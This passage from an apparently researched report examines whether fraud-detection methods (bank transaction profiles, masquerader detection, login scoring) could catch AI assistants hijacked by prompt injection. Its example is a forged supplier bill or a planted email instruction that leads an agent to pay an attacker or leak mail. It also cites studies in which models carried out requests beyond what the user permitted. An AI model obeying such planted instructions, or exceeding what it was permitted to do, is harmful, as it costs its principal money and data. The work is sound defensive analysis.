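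One exemption in European law gives a rough idea of what behavioural checks add. A payment company with a low fraud rate may skip strong authentication for a remote payment of up to €500 if its analysis of the payer's behaviour, location and other signs suggests that the risk is low. In 2024, card payments exempted this way had a fraud rate of 0.08% to 0.09%, about the same as the 0.091% for all remote card payments, including those with strong authentication. Recurring card payments that skipped strong authentication had a higher rate, 0.13% to 0.14%.

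The risk analysis therefore seems to pick out payments that are safe enough to go through without a second proof of identity, although the exemption's conditions also help by excluding large payments and companies with a poor record. A simpler exemption, for payees that customers have listed as trusted, had even less fraud in 2024. Remote card payments to those payees had a fraud rate of 0.02% to 0.03%, down from 0.19% in the second half of 2022. An agent's operator could offer Ruth the same kind of list without building a statistical profile of her.

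### Profiles against cloned phones

The best way to find out what profiles contribute is to run several detectors on the same accounts. Fawcett and Provost (1997) did this for mobile phones in *Adaptive Fraud Detection*. At the time, criminals could intercept a phone's identifying numbers over the air, program them into another phone and make calls at the owner's expense. The owner kept using the real phone, so the account contained both people's calls.

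Fawcett and Provost's program first compared fraudulent and legitimate calls within each account to find patterns typical of cloning, such as night-time calls from the Bronx. It kept the patterns that recurred across many accounts and built a monitor for each pattern. The monitor measured how many such calls were normal for an account during 30 days without fraud, then reported how far each later day's calls exceeded that level. A customer who worked nights in the Bronx would have a high normal level and wouldn't set off an alarm just by phoning from work. Finally, the program learned from labelled examples how much weight to give each monitor.

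The researchers tested the result on 5,000 account-days, each covering one account's calls on one day. A fifth of them contained fraud. They charged each detector $5 for a false alarm and 40 cents for every minute of fraudulent calls that it missed:

| Detector | Cost of errors |
|---|---|
| No alarms at all | $18,111 |
| Calls that overlap, or come from places too far apart | $17,578 |
| Unusually heavy use | $6,938 |
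| Combination of hand-made profiling methods | $6,557 |
| Learned monitors | $5,403 |

Checking for calls that one phone could not have made saved very little. Detecting heavy use produced most of the savings, and the learned monitors then reduced the remaining cost by about a fifth. This makes sense for cloning, because a second person's calls add to the account's usual total. A hijacked agent that forwards one email adds almost nothing to the day's activity, so an operator would have to rely on finer patterns than total use to detect it.

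The learned monitors classified 92% of account-days correctly, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 80%. The monitors made 400 errors in total, so they must have detected at least 60% of the 1,000 fraudulent account-days and wrongly flagged at most 10% of the 4,000 legitimate ones. Precision would have been lower in real use than in the test, because far fewer than one account-day in five would contain fraud.

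### A hundred calls a day

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection with a Neural-Network*, Ghosh and Reilly (1994) trained a neural network on a large sample of labelled transactions from a card issuer, then tested it on all account activity over the following two months. The network found about ten times as many defrauded accounts as rule-based detection, with one twentieth as many false alarms. Mellon Bank put the system into service. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement over rules came from using the customer's history.

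Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2018), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, studied more than 75 million card transactions collected over three years, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. Because a bank's investigators can check only a limited number of cases, they judged detectors by their precision among a fixed number of alerts a day. The pair of models that Carcillo and colleagues also used at Worldline had higher precision than a single model trained on all the labels together.

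A fixed number of alerts also limits the detection rate. If investigators check $K$ alerts a day and there are $N$ frauds a day, then

$$D = \frac{\text{precision} \times K}{N}.$$

Worldline's data contained about 200,000 transactions a day, so a fraud share of 0.2% means about 400 fraudulent transactions a day. With 100 alerts a day, investigators could directly check a quarter of these if every alert were correct, and one in eight if half were.

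The share of fraud caught is higher when counted by card than by payment, because one call can expose several fraudulent payments and let the bank block the card. In a 15-day sample of 2.4 million cards, thieves had used 0.13% of the cards, or about 208 a day. If investigators received 100 alerts a day and every alert was correct, they would reach just under half of those cards. These limits apply only to investigators' work, because automatic checks can also decline payments before an investigator looks at them.

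The scores themselves separated fraud from normal use well. Among cards with a score above 0.95 out of 1, 23.3% were fraudulent, and above 0.99 the proportion rose to 61.9%. To see how strong that evidence is, we can rewrite the precision formula as odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{D}{F}.$$

At a prevalence of 0.13%, a precision of 61.9% means that $D/F$ is about 1,250, so a defrauded card was about 1,250 times as likely as a legitimate one to score above 0.99. If a detector separated hijacked from legitimate agent sessions equally well, and one session in 10,000 were hijacked, only about 11% of its alerts would be real. High precision at a strict threshold also doesn't imply a high detection rate, because the detector misses every fraud that scores below the threshold.

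This separation depended on labelled fraud. Carcillo and colleagues also tried six methods that look for unusual transactions without using labels, and all of them performed very poorly. These methods compared each transaction with the rest of the data, so a profile built for each customer might still work. But the result suggests that an agent operator with no confirmed hijackings to train on can't expect a general search for odd actions to catch hijackings as well as a bank's trained model catches fraud.

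Looking for new kinds of fraud didn't help much either. When the researchers used 5 of the 100 daily checks on randomly chosen transactions, precision fell. Precision rose by 5.8% when they instead used all 100 checks on the riskiest transactions and added 1,000 randomly chosen unchecked transactions to the training data, labelled as genuine.

### Why public benchmarks look better

Few researchers have access to data like Worldline's. Lucas and Jurgovsky found only one public set of real card transactions, a sample of about 280,000, and warn that no public data reflect the size and variety of real card payments. Its publishers had mathematically combined most of the features to protect privacy. The set also has no card or customer numbers, so researchers can't group one person's payments into a profile or use the set to test how well personal baselines catch fraud.

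The sample covers two days and contains 492 frauds. A test set made from a fifth of the data contains about 98 frauds, so each one changes the detection rate by about a percentage point. A random split lets the model learn from payments made after the ones in the test, including payments from the same burst of fraud. The model also gets every label at once, while a bank has to wait to learn which payments were fraudulent.

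The choice of measure can make the result look better still. With fraud at 0.2%, a model that labels every payment genuine is 99.8% accurate. Some researchers remove most of the genuine payments to balance the training data, which is reasonable, but doing the same to the test data is misleading. Suppose a detector catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of genuine payments. In a test with equal numbers of each, its precision is 98.9%. At a fraud share of 0.2%, its precision falls to 15.3%. Across all European card payments, of which 0.015% are fraudulent, it would be about 1.3%.

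Lucas and Jurgovsky recommend measures that better reflect how a bank works, such as precision among the $K$ highest-scoring transactions, which is the share of them that are fraudulent. They also discuss judging a model only at detection rates below 20%, because investigators can check so few alerts. A model that does well over the full range of detection rates can still include too many honest customers among the 100 that a bank calls.

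## Fraud inside a genuine session

In most of the fraud described so far, a stranger uses the account. A hijacked agent is harder to spot because the session belongs to the principal. Banks have the same difficulty when malware on a customer's computer sends a payment after she logs in, or when a scammer persuades a customer to make the payment herself.

### Malware in the customer's browser

A banking Trojan is a malicious program that can alter web pages and payment orders inside the victim's browser. Suppose Ruth logs in to her bank and pays a supplier €400. The Trojan can send the bank an order to pay someone else while her screen shows the payment she expected. The order comes from her own computer after a proper login, so it passes the bank's identity checks. Some Trojans also infect the customer's phone and steal the one-time codes the bank sends by text.

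In a 2018 paper, Carminati and colleagues tested whether Banksealer could catch such payments and whether it needed a separate profile of each customer to do so. They compared the usual version with one that applied the same scoring formula to a single profile of all customers' pooled transfers. Both versions learned from seven months of real transfers at the Italian bank, then ranked the final month's payments by risk.

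The researchers inserted the imitation frauds they had written with the bank's experts among the payments of randomly chosen customers. To imitate stolen credentials, they added a transfer of €10,000 to €50,000 at a random time, from an internet address in Italy or abroad. To imitate a redirected payment, they added a transfer of the same size from the customer's own address, within ten minutes of a genuine payment. The money went to an unfamiliar account in Italy or abroad.

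The planted frauds made up 1% of payments, and the researchers counted how many appeared in the top 1% of the ranking. They repeated each test 30 times with new victims and averaged the results. Since the list had exactly as many places as there were frauds, every missed fraud left a place for an honest payment. The detection rate and the precision are therefore the same number:

| Planted fraud | Personal profiles, customers with enough history | Personal profiles, all customers | Pooled profile |
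|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials, foreign address and recipient | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Stolen credentials, national address and recipient | 91% | 79% | 77% |
| Redirected payment, foreign recipient | 81% | 69% | 77% |
| Redirected payment, national recipient | 45% | 30% | 18% |

### Why the detection rates differ

The most important comparison for agents is between the 91% and the 45%. Both kinds of fraud involved the same range of amounts and a new recipient in Italy, but they differed in where the order came from and at what time of day. Personal profiles caught half as many frauds when the connection and the hour were normal for the customer. Much of their success against stolen credentials therefore came from signs that somebody else was using the account, which a hijacked agent doesn't give.

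The pooled profile fell even further, from 77% to 18%. A transfer of €20,000 is highly unusual for a customer who has never sent more than a few hundred euros, but routine for a business that sends that much every week. A pooled profile gives both transfers the same score for the amount. The recipient's account also adds little information, because almost any account is rare among the transfers of 93,000 customers.

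The gap between the pooled and personal profiles mostly disappears when the recipient is foreign. The pooled profile then caught 77% of redirected payments, and personal profiles caught 81%. Most customers send money within Italy, so a foreign account looks unusual in the pooled profile as well as in most personal ones.

These results for personal profiles cover only customers with enough past payments to build one. Including customers with little history cut the detection rate for redirected payments from 45% to 30% when the recipient was in Italy, and from 81% to 69% when the recipient was abroad. The 69% is below the pooled profile's rate. Carminati and colleagues suggest using the pooled profile for customers with too little history. An agent's operator would probably need to do the same for new principals, and for any kind of action that a principal rarely requests.

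The researchers also simulated a thief who takes a small amount every day for a month, during working hours. When each theft was between €50 and €100 and went to an Italian account, personal profiles of single payments caught 37% and the pooled profile caught 7%. The pooled result was worse than chance, because its false-alarm rate of 26% implies that it flagged more than a fifth of all payments, and flagging that many at random would have caught more than a fifth of the frauds. Small payments to Italian accounts are so common that the pooled profile ranked these thefts as less suspicious than most honest payments.

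Banksealer's temporal profile, which adds up each customer's payments over time, did much better, at 68%. Thirty extra payments in a month were unusual, even though each theft was ordinary on its own. An operator could likewise total what an agent sends or spends over several weeks, but this wouldn't help against a hijacking that needs only one action.

### What planted frauds can show

Planted frauds work well for comparing two detectors. Both versions of Banksealer ranked the same honest payments and the same attacks, so the advantage of personal profiles over the pooled one is real for attacks of this kind. The researchers could also see which clues mattered, because they could change the recipient's country while keeping the rest of the attack the same.

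The detection rates depend on choices that real criminals might not make, and the biggest problem is the amounts. Carminati and colleagues describe a redirected payment as an existing transfer diverted to a different recipient, which need not change the amount. But they imitated this fraud by adding transfers of at least €10,000, large enough to stand out in most customers' histories. If a Trojan diverted Ruth's €400, only the recipient's account would be new to her.

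Banksealer's ranking widens this difference because it multiplies the anomaly score by the amount. With the illustrative weights used earlier for Ruth's forged bill, a €20,000 transfer to a new account in her own country would have an anomaly score of about 1.4, compared with 0.46 for the €400 bill. Once multiplied by the amounts, the transfer's score would be about 150 times the bill's. A detection rate of 45% is therefore probably too optimistic for payments of the size that Ruth's assistant usually makes.

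The share of fraud was also much higher than a bank would normally see. For redirected payments to Italian accounts, personal profiles flagged about 0.5% of honest payments. If one payment in 10,000 were fraudulent instead of one in 100, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, precision would fall from 45% to less than 1%.

The simulated thieves also didn't adjust their payments to fit the victim's profile. Carminati and colleagues tested thieves who did so separately. Any real fraud the bank had missed would have counted as an honest payment.

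### When the customer makes the payment herself

BioCatch, which sells behavioural fraud detection, writes in a foreword to UK Finance's 2026 report that malware and remote-access attacks have declined in Britain. Its data from nine British institutions show a 62% rise in scam attempts in 2025, which it attributes to more manipulation of customers.

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks the account holder into sending money. The payment is "authorised" because she approves it, and "push" because she tells her own bank to send it. She may be paying for a car that doesn't exist, or moving her savings because a caller claims to be from her bank.

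UK Finance reports these losses separately from remote banking fraud, in which a criminal gets into the account and makes the transfer. Comparing the two gives a better idea of the difference between an impostor and a deceived customer than comparing APP fraud with card fraud, since both mostly involve bank transfers:

| UK bank transfers | Criminal gets into the account | Customer is tricked into paying |
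|---|---|---|
| Losses, 2020 | £197.3m | £420.7m |
| Losses, 2025 | £104.4m | £576.4m |
| Cases, 2025 | 37,646 | 248,070 |
| Average loss per case, 2025 | £2,773 | £2,323 |
| Share of attempted value prevented, 2025 | 70% | Not published |

Between 2020 and 2025, losses to account intruders fell by 47%, while losses to APP fraud rose by 37%. The average loss per case is similar, so the difference comes mainly from the number of cases. These figures fit the idea that better identity checks have pushed criminals towards persuading customers to send the money themselves, although online marketplaces and social media have also made it easier to find victims.

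APP fraud has kept growing in 2026. Business Quarter reports 138,345 cases in the first half of the year, with losses of £316 million, 22% more than a year earlier. APP fraud now accounts for 48% of British payment fraud losses, up from 35% in 2020.

The pattern is similar elsewhere in Europe. The EBA (2025) put fraud losses on credit transfers (ordinary bank transfers) at €2.2 billion in 2024, up 16% in a year. Customers bore about 85% of those losses, mainly because scammers had tricked them into starting the payment. According to Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit 2.5bn* (2025), scammers manipulated the payer in more than half of fraudulent transfers by value, a share that had risen sharply since 2023.

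Card fraud is very different from credit transfer fraud. In Cyprus, for example, Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026) reports that manipulation accounted for 59% of fraudulent credit transfers, whereas 97% of card fraud was unauthorised. A bank's success in stopping card fraud is therefore weak evidence of how well it would detect a deceived customer.

### How much of it banks stop

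UK Finance estimates that banks prevent 70% of attempted unauthorised payment fraud, but it gives no equivalent figure for APP fraud. Such a figure would be hard to calculate. If Ruth abandons a payment after reading a warning, the bank may never learn whether the recipient was a criminal. If she goes ahead, the bank may not find out for years, because victims of investment and romance scams can take that long to realise they have been defrauded.

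BioCatch counted 62% more scam attempts in 2025 at the institutions it covers, while confirmed APP cases across the industry rose by only 7%. This may mean that banks or their customers stopped a larger share of scams than before. But the two figures cover different sets of institutions, and BioCatch's count also depends on what its software flags.

Banks have had more success against some scams than others. UK Finance divides APP fraud into two groups. In malicious redirection, the customer means to pay someone legitimate, such as her solicitor, but a criminal gets her to send the money elsewhere. This group includes Ruth's forged supplier bill, which UK Finance would class as an invoice and mandate scam. In malicious payee fraud, the customer pays the person she meant to pay, but that person is a criminal.

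Redirection made up more than half of APP losses in 2020, but just under a quarter (£139 million) in 2025. Invoice and mandate scams cost £41.3 million, the lowest figure since 2020. Losses to malicious payee fraud rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million, with records in all four of its categories.

A profile of the customer's habits is particularly weak against long scams. UK Finance notes that investment scams often begin with small payments that may not look unusual, which makes the later, larger ones harder to detect. Victims of romance scams made an average of 9.7 payments each. By the tenth payment, the scammer's account could be one of the most familiar recipients in Ruth's profile, and would then add little or nothing to her anomaly score.

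### Signals beyond the customer's habits

Banks therefore look for evidence outside the customer's own history. One simple check, confirmation of payee, compares the name the customer enters with the name on the receiving account. If Ruth's forged bill names her usual supplier but gives a criminal's account number, the names should not match. UK Finance says this check and on-screen warnings may help against redirection. They do much less against an investment scam, because the name matches and the victim already trusts the account's owner.

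The recipient's history can help when the payer's history looks normal. A receiving bank may know that an account is new, or that money leaves it as soon as it arrives. Both are typical of money mules, people who let criminals move stolen money through their accounts. British reimbursement rules divide liability between the sending and receiving firms (Regulation Tomorrow, *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, 2026), so receiving banks have a reason to look for such accounts.

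Banks also share what they find. UK Finance's intelligence unit recorded the disruption of 12,438 money mules in 2025. Its members exchanged more than 929,000 intelligence records, and it attributes £4.9 million in savings to those exchanges. The savings equal less than 1% of the year's APP losses, but they don't measure everything banks achieve by checking recipients, since a bank can also block a payment using its own records.

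Mobile networks can supply another clue, because a customer who makes a large transfer to a new account while on a long phone call may be following a scammer's instructions. UK Finance describes a scheme called Scams Signal that passes real-time information from mobile networks to banks, but gives no figures for how many scams it catches. Its reach is probably limited, because only 16% of APP cases in the first half of 2026 began on telecommunications networks, although those cases accounted for 33% of losses.

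Sometimes the most useful clue to a fraud is in the bank branch. In April 2025, two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 came to their branch for another £15,000. The roofers had followed them in a van and were waiting outside. A member of staff called the police, who arrested both roofers. Bank staff are trained to recognise such situations, and in 2025 they prevented £58.8 million in losses by calling the police. That is about a tenth of what victims of APP fraud lost that year.

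Another option is to check recipients against a list of legitimate ones. UK Finance says a shared list of registered investment firms is helping to reduce investment scams, yet losses to those scams rose by 40% in 2025, to £221.5 million. Some of that money left victims' accounts in earlier years, and losses might have risen more without the list. As with the mobile signals, we have no comparison of similar payments with and without the check.

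### How a hijacked agent compares

If a hijacked assistant sends Ruth's money to an attacker, she is in much the same position as the victim of a Trojan. She has logged in properly, asked for something else, and doesn't know about the payment. The result for redirected payments is therefore a better guide to her case than the result for stolen credentials, although the redirected payments were large, which probably made them easier to detect.

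A step-up check should work better against a hijacked agent than against a Trojan. A Trojan that controls both the computer and the phone can hide the real payment and steal the code. With a hijacked agent, the operator can send a confirmation request to Ruth's phone through a channel the agent can't change, showing the true recipient and amount. If she never asked for the payment, she has good reason to refuse it.

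The assistant is more like the victim of a scam, since it has the authority to pay and acts on a lie. But its operator has evidence that a bank usually lacks. UK Finance traces 66% of APP cases in 2025 to online sources, where the bank has no part in the conversation. The email that deceives an agent passes through the operator's system, so the operator can check whether a new account number came from Ruth or from a stranger's message to her, without needing her payment history.

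Other differences favour the attacker. A romance scammer may need weeks to gain a person's trust, and the growing payments over that time can raise suspicion. An agent can read a planted instruction and act on it within the same task, so there may be no earlier suspicious payments to detect.

In the forged bill example, the same email could deceive both the assistant and Ruth. A step-up check then helps only if it shows her that the supplier has always used another account, or that the name on the new account doesn't match the supplier's.

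Open banking is a closer parallel to an agent with access to money, because customers let another company's app start payments from their bank accounts. In Britain, APP fraud makes up more than two thirds of reported open-banking fraud cases, according to Open Banking (2026), which oversees the system. Variable recurring payments, which an app can make within limits the customer has approved, have less fraud than single payments. The limits may help, but many of these payments move money between a customer's own accounts, which is safer anyway. An operator could set similar limits on what Ruth's assistant may pay without asking.

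Recipient history may also be more useful to an agent's operator than to a single bank customer. An attacker who sends the same email to a thousand inboxes needs an account to receive the money. If the agents of twenty unrelated principals start paying the same new account on one day, the operator could spot the pattern even if each payment looks ordinary for that principal. The attacker could spread the payments across more accounts, but would then need more money mules.

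That cost largely disappears when the attacker wants information instead of money. A new email address is free, so an attacker can use a different one for every victim, and no address will have a history to check. An instruction to mark Ruth's contract deadline as read doesn't need a recipient.

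## What an agent's history reveals about its principal

A bank's record of Ruth covers her payments and logins. The operator of her assistant can log every tool call, including those that move no money, and so can build a profile from much more data. But the extra data only helps if it reflects Ruth's own habits, and much of what an agent does depends on its underlying model or its current task.

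### What an operator can record

A tool call consists of the tool's name and its arguments, such as the address and text of an email. Together with the time and the earlier steps of the session, this gives an operator seven things to count. The figures for Ruth are invented and cover one year:

| What the operator records | Ruth's past year |
|---|---|
| Tool | Mostly reading mail; 700 emails sent, 66 payments made |
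| Recipient | 31 correspondents; 60 payments to payees she had paid before, 6 to new ones |
| Amount | 62 payments under €500, 4 between €500 and €1,000 |
| Kind of data | Sends translations and invoices, never identity documents or whole mail folders |
| Destination | Files leave as email attachments; every supplier has kept the same bank account |
| Time | 60 payments in working hours, 6 in the evening |
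| Order of steps | Opens a bill, finds the payee in the saved list, pays |

The kind of data an agent uses and the order of its steps have no equivalent in card records. These two features help most against an attacker who wants information, since that attack involves no payment.

### Scoring three payments

The anomaly score $-\log P(a \mid H)$ turns these counts into one number. As in Banksealer, the operator can score each feature separately and add up the results, and it needs a way to handle values that have never occurred. Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *Who Are You?*, reserved some probability for new values when they scored logins to the professional network LinkedIn. In the simplest version of their method, a value that has occurred $c$ times in $N$ records gets

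$$P = \frac{c}{N+1}, \quad\text{and any new value gets}\quad P = \frac{1}{N+1}.$$

Here are the scores for a routine bill, the holiday deposit and the forged bill from the earlier examples. Unlike Banksealer's, this profile includes a term for the account given the supplier. Ruth has paid this supplier 12 times.

| Feature | Routine: €400, usual account | First-time request: €1,200 deposit | Hijacked: €400, forged account |
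|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | Known: 0.1 | New: 2.4 | Known: 0.1 |
| Account for this payee | Same: 0.1 | Nothing to compare: 0 | Different: 2.6 |
| Amount | Usual: 0.1 | Never so high: 4.2 | Usual: 0.1 |
| Time | Working hours: 0.1 | Evening: 2.4 | Working hours: 0.1 |
| **Score** | **0.4** | **9.0** | **2.9** |

The forged bill now stands out from the routine one and scores slightly above a small daytime payment to a new plumber, which would get 2.6. A threshold of 2.7 would flag the forgery but not the plumber's payment. It would also flag the holiday deposit and at least the four payments over €500 that Ruth made last year. An alert every few months may be tolerable, but any threshold low enough to flag the forged bill will also flag the deposit.

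The result also depends on how often Ruth has paid this supplier. After only one earlier payment, the changed account would add $\log 2$, or 0.7, and the forged bill would score 1.0. The score would pass 2.7 only after eleven earlier payments, almost a year of monthly bills.

Other principals' records can help here. When a LinkedIn member logged in from a new internet address, Freeman and colleagues fell back on how often the member had used that internet provider, and then that country. An agent's operator could similarly fall back on how often, across all its principals, known payees change accounts. If this happens in one payment in 200, a change from the account number in Ruth's history adds $\log 200$, or 5.3, even if that history contains only one earlier payment to the payee.

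Scores for hijackings that involve no payment vary widely. Forwarding a whole mail folder to an unknown address combines two things that have never happened in 700 sent emails, so it scores about 13. Marking the contract deadline as read would still score close to zero.

### Telling people apart by their commands

This works only if people's habits are distinctive and reasonably stable. Computer security researchers tested that assumption long before AI agents existed by trying to detect masqueraders, people who use somebody else's account.

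In the best-known experiment, reported in *Computer Intrusion* (2001), Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues collected 15,000 commands from each of about 70 Unix users. They chose 50 users as victims and kept the other 20 as masqueraders. They used each victim's first 5,000 commands to build a profile, then divided the later commands into blocks of 100 and inserted blocks from the masqueraders at random. The analysts didn't know where the insertions were. The 40 masquerades made up 4.7% of the test data.

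The team compared six methods:

| Method | What raises the score | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Commands new to this user, especially ones that few people use | 39% | 1.4% |
| Bayes one-step Markov | Unusual steps from one command to the next | 69% | 6.7% |
| Hybrid multistep Markov | Unusual longer sequences, or unusual frequencies when many commands are rare | 49% | 3.2% |
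| IPAM | Commands that are hard to predict from the one before | 41% | 2.7% |
| Sequence-match | Runs of ten commands unlike the user's earlier runs | 37% | 3.7% |
| Compression | Commands that compress poorly alongside the user's earlier ones | 34% | 5.0% |

People's habits are therefore distinctive enough to help, but too irregular for any of these methods to work alone, as Schonlau and colleagues conclude. The test was deliberately hard because the masqueraders were the users' colleagues doing their normal work, whereas a real intruder might do something stranger. The logs also left out the commands' arguments to protect privacy, so they showed that someone had copied a file but not which file.

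Almost half of the different commands in the training data were each used by only one user, which is why uniqueness worked well despite being the simplest method. An agent's operator may not have this advantage. Thousands of principals use the same assistant with the same few tools, so the differences between them must come from the arguments to those tools: whom they pay, whom they write to and what they send.

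Four of the methods used thresholds meant to produce false alarms on 1% of legitimate blocks. All four exceeded that target, one by almost seven times. The false alarms often came in long runs, as we would expect if a user had started a new project that the old profile didn't fit. An operator that sets a threshold on last year's data can also expect more false alarms than it intended.

The methods also needed many commands to detect masquerades. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 1%, most caught 15% to 30% of them in the first block and 40% to 50% after about ten blocks, or 1,000 commands. A hijacked assistant might do harm much sooner, for example by paying a forged bill in five tool calls.

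Later work on the same data improved detection by 56% at a false-alarm rate of 1.3%. If the baseline was the uniqueness method, the improved detector would catch about 61% of masquerade blocks. Researchers also got encouraging results from sequences of only 10 commands, which is closer to the length of an agent's task.

A bigger improvement came from looking at what an intruder needs to do. The owner of a computer knows roughly where her files are, while an intruder has to look around. *Masquerade Attack Detection Using a Search Behavior Modeling Approach* reports that profiles of how people search detected every masquerader in a new dataset, with a false alarm rate of 1.4%. The masqueraders in that dataset were people acting as intruders, rather than colleagues doing their usual work. A hijacked agent told to find Ruth's bank statements might also search widely, but so might an agent on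 a legitimate task, because it often has to discover where things are.

### Scoring logins against a member's history

A masquerader types hundreds of commands, but a website has to judge a login immediately. Freeman and colleagues did this for LinkedIn with two features, the internet address and the browser. Leaving out an adjustment for how often each member is attacked, their score for a login by member $u$ is

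$$g_u = \prod_k R(x_k)\,\frac{p(x_k)}{p(x_k \mid u)},$$

where $x_k$ is the value of feature $k$, $p(x_k)$ is its share of all logins and $p(x_k \mid u)$ is its share of this member's legitimate ones. $R(x_k)$ is its reputation, an estimate of how likely a login with that value is to be an attack. A browser that accounts for 1% of all logins but half of Ruth's multiplies her score by 0.02. If it accounted for only 0.1% of hers, it would multiply the score by 10.

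The researchers built histories from logins in the second half of 2014 and tested the method on the first half of 2015. The test included about 300,000 legitimate logins, a real attack by a botnet (a network of infected computers) and accounts that LinkedIn's security team had confirmed as compromised. They also simulated four attackers who all knew the password but differed in how well they imitated the member. The threshold allowed false alarms on 10% of legitimate logins, and each false alarm would mean asking an honest member for extra proof, such as a code sent by text message.

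| Attack | Detection rate | Without reputation scores |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated: password only | 100% | 99% |
| Simulated: botnet with varied addresses and browsers | 99% | 97% |
| Simulated: address in the member's country | 99% | 80% |
| Simulated: same country and the member's exact browser | 74% | 19% |
| Real botnet | 95% | 99% |
| Real compromised accounts | 77% | 60% |

The most skilled imitator, who copies the member's browser and country, is the most relevant to agents. Without reputation scores, the method caught only 19% of this attacker's logins, compared with the 10% it would have caught by flagging 10% of logins at random. Most of the 74% detection rate therefore came from knowing which internet addresses attackers use, and the member's own history added little against this attacker. A hijacked agent always matches on browser and country, so an operator would need reputation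 scores for something the attacker must change, such as the account receiving the money.

The 77% for compromised accounts is impressive because these attackers had already got past LinkedIn's existing defences. In 93% of cases they logged in from a country the member had used before, so a simple rule of querying logins from new countries would have missed them.

Short histories reduced detection surprisingly little. Almost three quarters of members had fewer than eight logins on record, and the method caught 75% of compromises among them, compared with 77% among the rest. People tend to keep the same browser and internet provider, so a few logins are enough to learn which ones they use. Ruth's payments vary much more, so she would need a longer record before a new payee or a large amount would be evidence of hijacking.

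### What changes when an agent does the work

People use agents for jobs they haven't done before, and an agent may choose steps its principal never specified or use a system she never opens herself. A detector based on her past work would flag all of this, even though novelty is part of what makes an agent useful.

Rare tasks are hard to compare with past behaviour even when no agent is involved. Pogorelec (2026), in *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, reports on a survey by the security company Abnormal AI. One respondent, a healthcare security leader, described authorised users who log in several times over three months and then stay away for up to a year. Nearly half of the respondents said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing what is normal for AI agents, while about two in five said theirs were very or extremely effective. These are opinions,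 not measured error rates, and Abnormal AI sells behavioural monitoring, but the responses suggest that the difficulty is common.

The agent's model also affects what appears in the log. The Unix users typed most of their own commands, so the order of the commands was largely a personal habit. An assistant's model determines whether it searches the mailbox before opening a bill, and an update may change that. Salesforce, which runs AI agents for other businesses, had a related problem, according to a summary of *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a talk by two of its security staff. Its team measured the complexity of database queries, expecting thieves to write complicated ones. But the agents wrote the queries, so the measure mostly reflected how customers had designed their agents, and the team abandoned it.

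If an operator profiles the order in which an agent takes steps, a model update could make every principal's agent look unusual at once. Comparing each agent with others on the new model would help. It would be safer still to give most weight to results that matter to the principal whichever model produces them, such as who received money and which files left the principal's account.

Building a profile also takes time. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly software could learn one person's preferences. An assistant watched the screens of ten people for a week and learned when to offer help. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.199 to 0.515. This was a large improvement for one week, but the final score was still mediocre, even though the assistant had far more to learn from than a log of tool calls. The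 study did not involve attacks, so it is only indirect evidence about detecting hijackings.

### Usual and authorised

Even a long and perfectly regular history would show only what Ruth has authorised before. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote emails and gave each one to an assistant under two instructions. For example, the user asked only for a summary of her legal mail in one, and asked the assistant to confirm receipt of contracts in the other. Sending a colleague the same acknowledgement is right only under the second instruction. LLaMA-3.3-70B, an openly available model, replied in over 97% of cases when it had permission and in about half when it didn't. If Ruth's assistant often acknowledged that colleague's emails, a personal baseline would give both the authorised and the unauthorised reply a low anomaly score.

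The two researchers also give a formal version of their argument that no fixed policy can stop every such attack. Suppose Ruth's supplier really has changed banks and emails her the new account number. In another version of events, a forger sends an identical email. If the agent has no way to verify the claim, its evidence is the same in both cases, so it must pay with the same probability $q$. Its two possible errors then add up to a constant:

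$$\underbrace{(1-q)}_{\text{refuses the real supplier}} + \underbrace{q}_{\text{pays the forger}} = 1.$$

Any change in policy that reduces one error increases the other by the same amount. Ruth's history is part of the evidence, but it is the same in both cases because the supplier has always used the old account. A personal baseline would flag the new account both times, whereas a phone call to the supplier could show which email is real. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't prove that there will always be cases that no available check can settle.

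History is more useful for working out the limits of a vague instruction. The researchers wrote 300 scenarios in which a user let an agent handle certain requests from another person without saying what was excluded. The agent then received a request that went too far. In one version this came immediately, and in the other it followed between one and ten legitimate requests:

| Model | Carried out the excessive request, no history | With history |
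|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

The agents still carried out more than 90% of legitimate requests, so they had not simply become more cautious. They judged the new request against the earlier ones in their context, and no detector calculated an anomaly score. How much the history helped depended heavily on the model, and even with it, two of the three models carried out about a quarter of the excessive requests.

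### Predicting what a user would permit

Another option is to record Ruth's decisions about what the assistant may do, and predict her next one. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with about 200 people in the United States. Participants spent around 18 minutes training an imaginary assistant. For each piece of personal data it would share with a tool, they could answer "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never". A quarter of the permission questions included data that the task didn't need.

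People were most consistent when the stakes were low. About 85% of participants either allowed everything or refused everything for entertainment and smart-home tasks, but only 32% to 44% did so for shopping, finance and travel. An agent's operator would therefore find Ruth's decisions hardest to predict in the areas where a hijacking could harm her most.

The researchers gave a language model each participant's earlier answers and combined its predictions with the answers of similar participants. The combined system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Without any of the participant's own answers, accuracy was 66.9%, and answers from one to four earlier requests raised accuracy by 10.8%. When the system predicted only the decisions it was most confident about, its accuracy reached 94.4%, but this left at least a quarter of the decisions to the user.

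These numbers are less impressive than they look, because participants usually agreed to share their data. The system's precision was 92.8% and its recall 85.2%. If both figures refer to decisions to share, they imply that participants agreed about 70% of the time, so a program that always shared the data would have been right equally often. They also imply that the system would have shared about 15% of the data that participants wanted to withhold.

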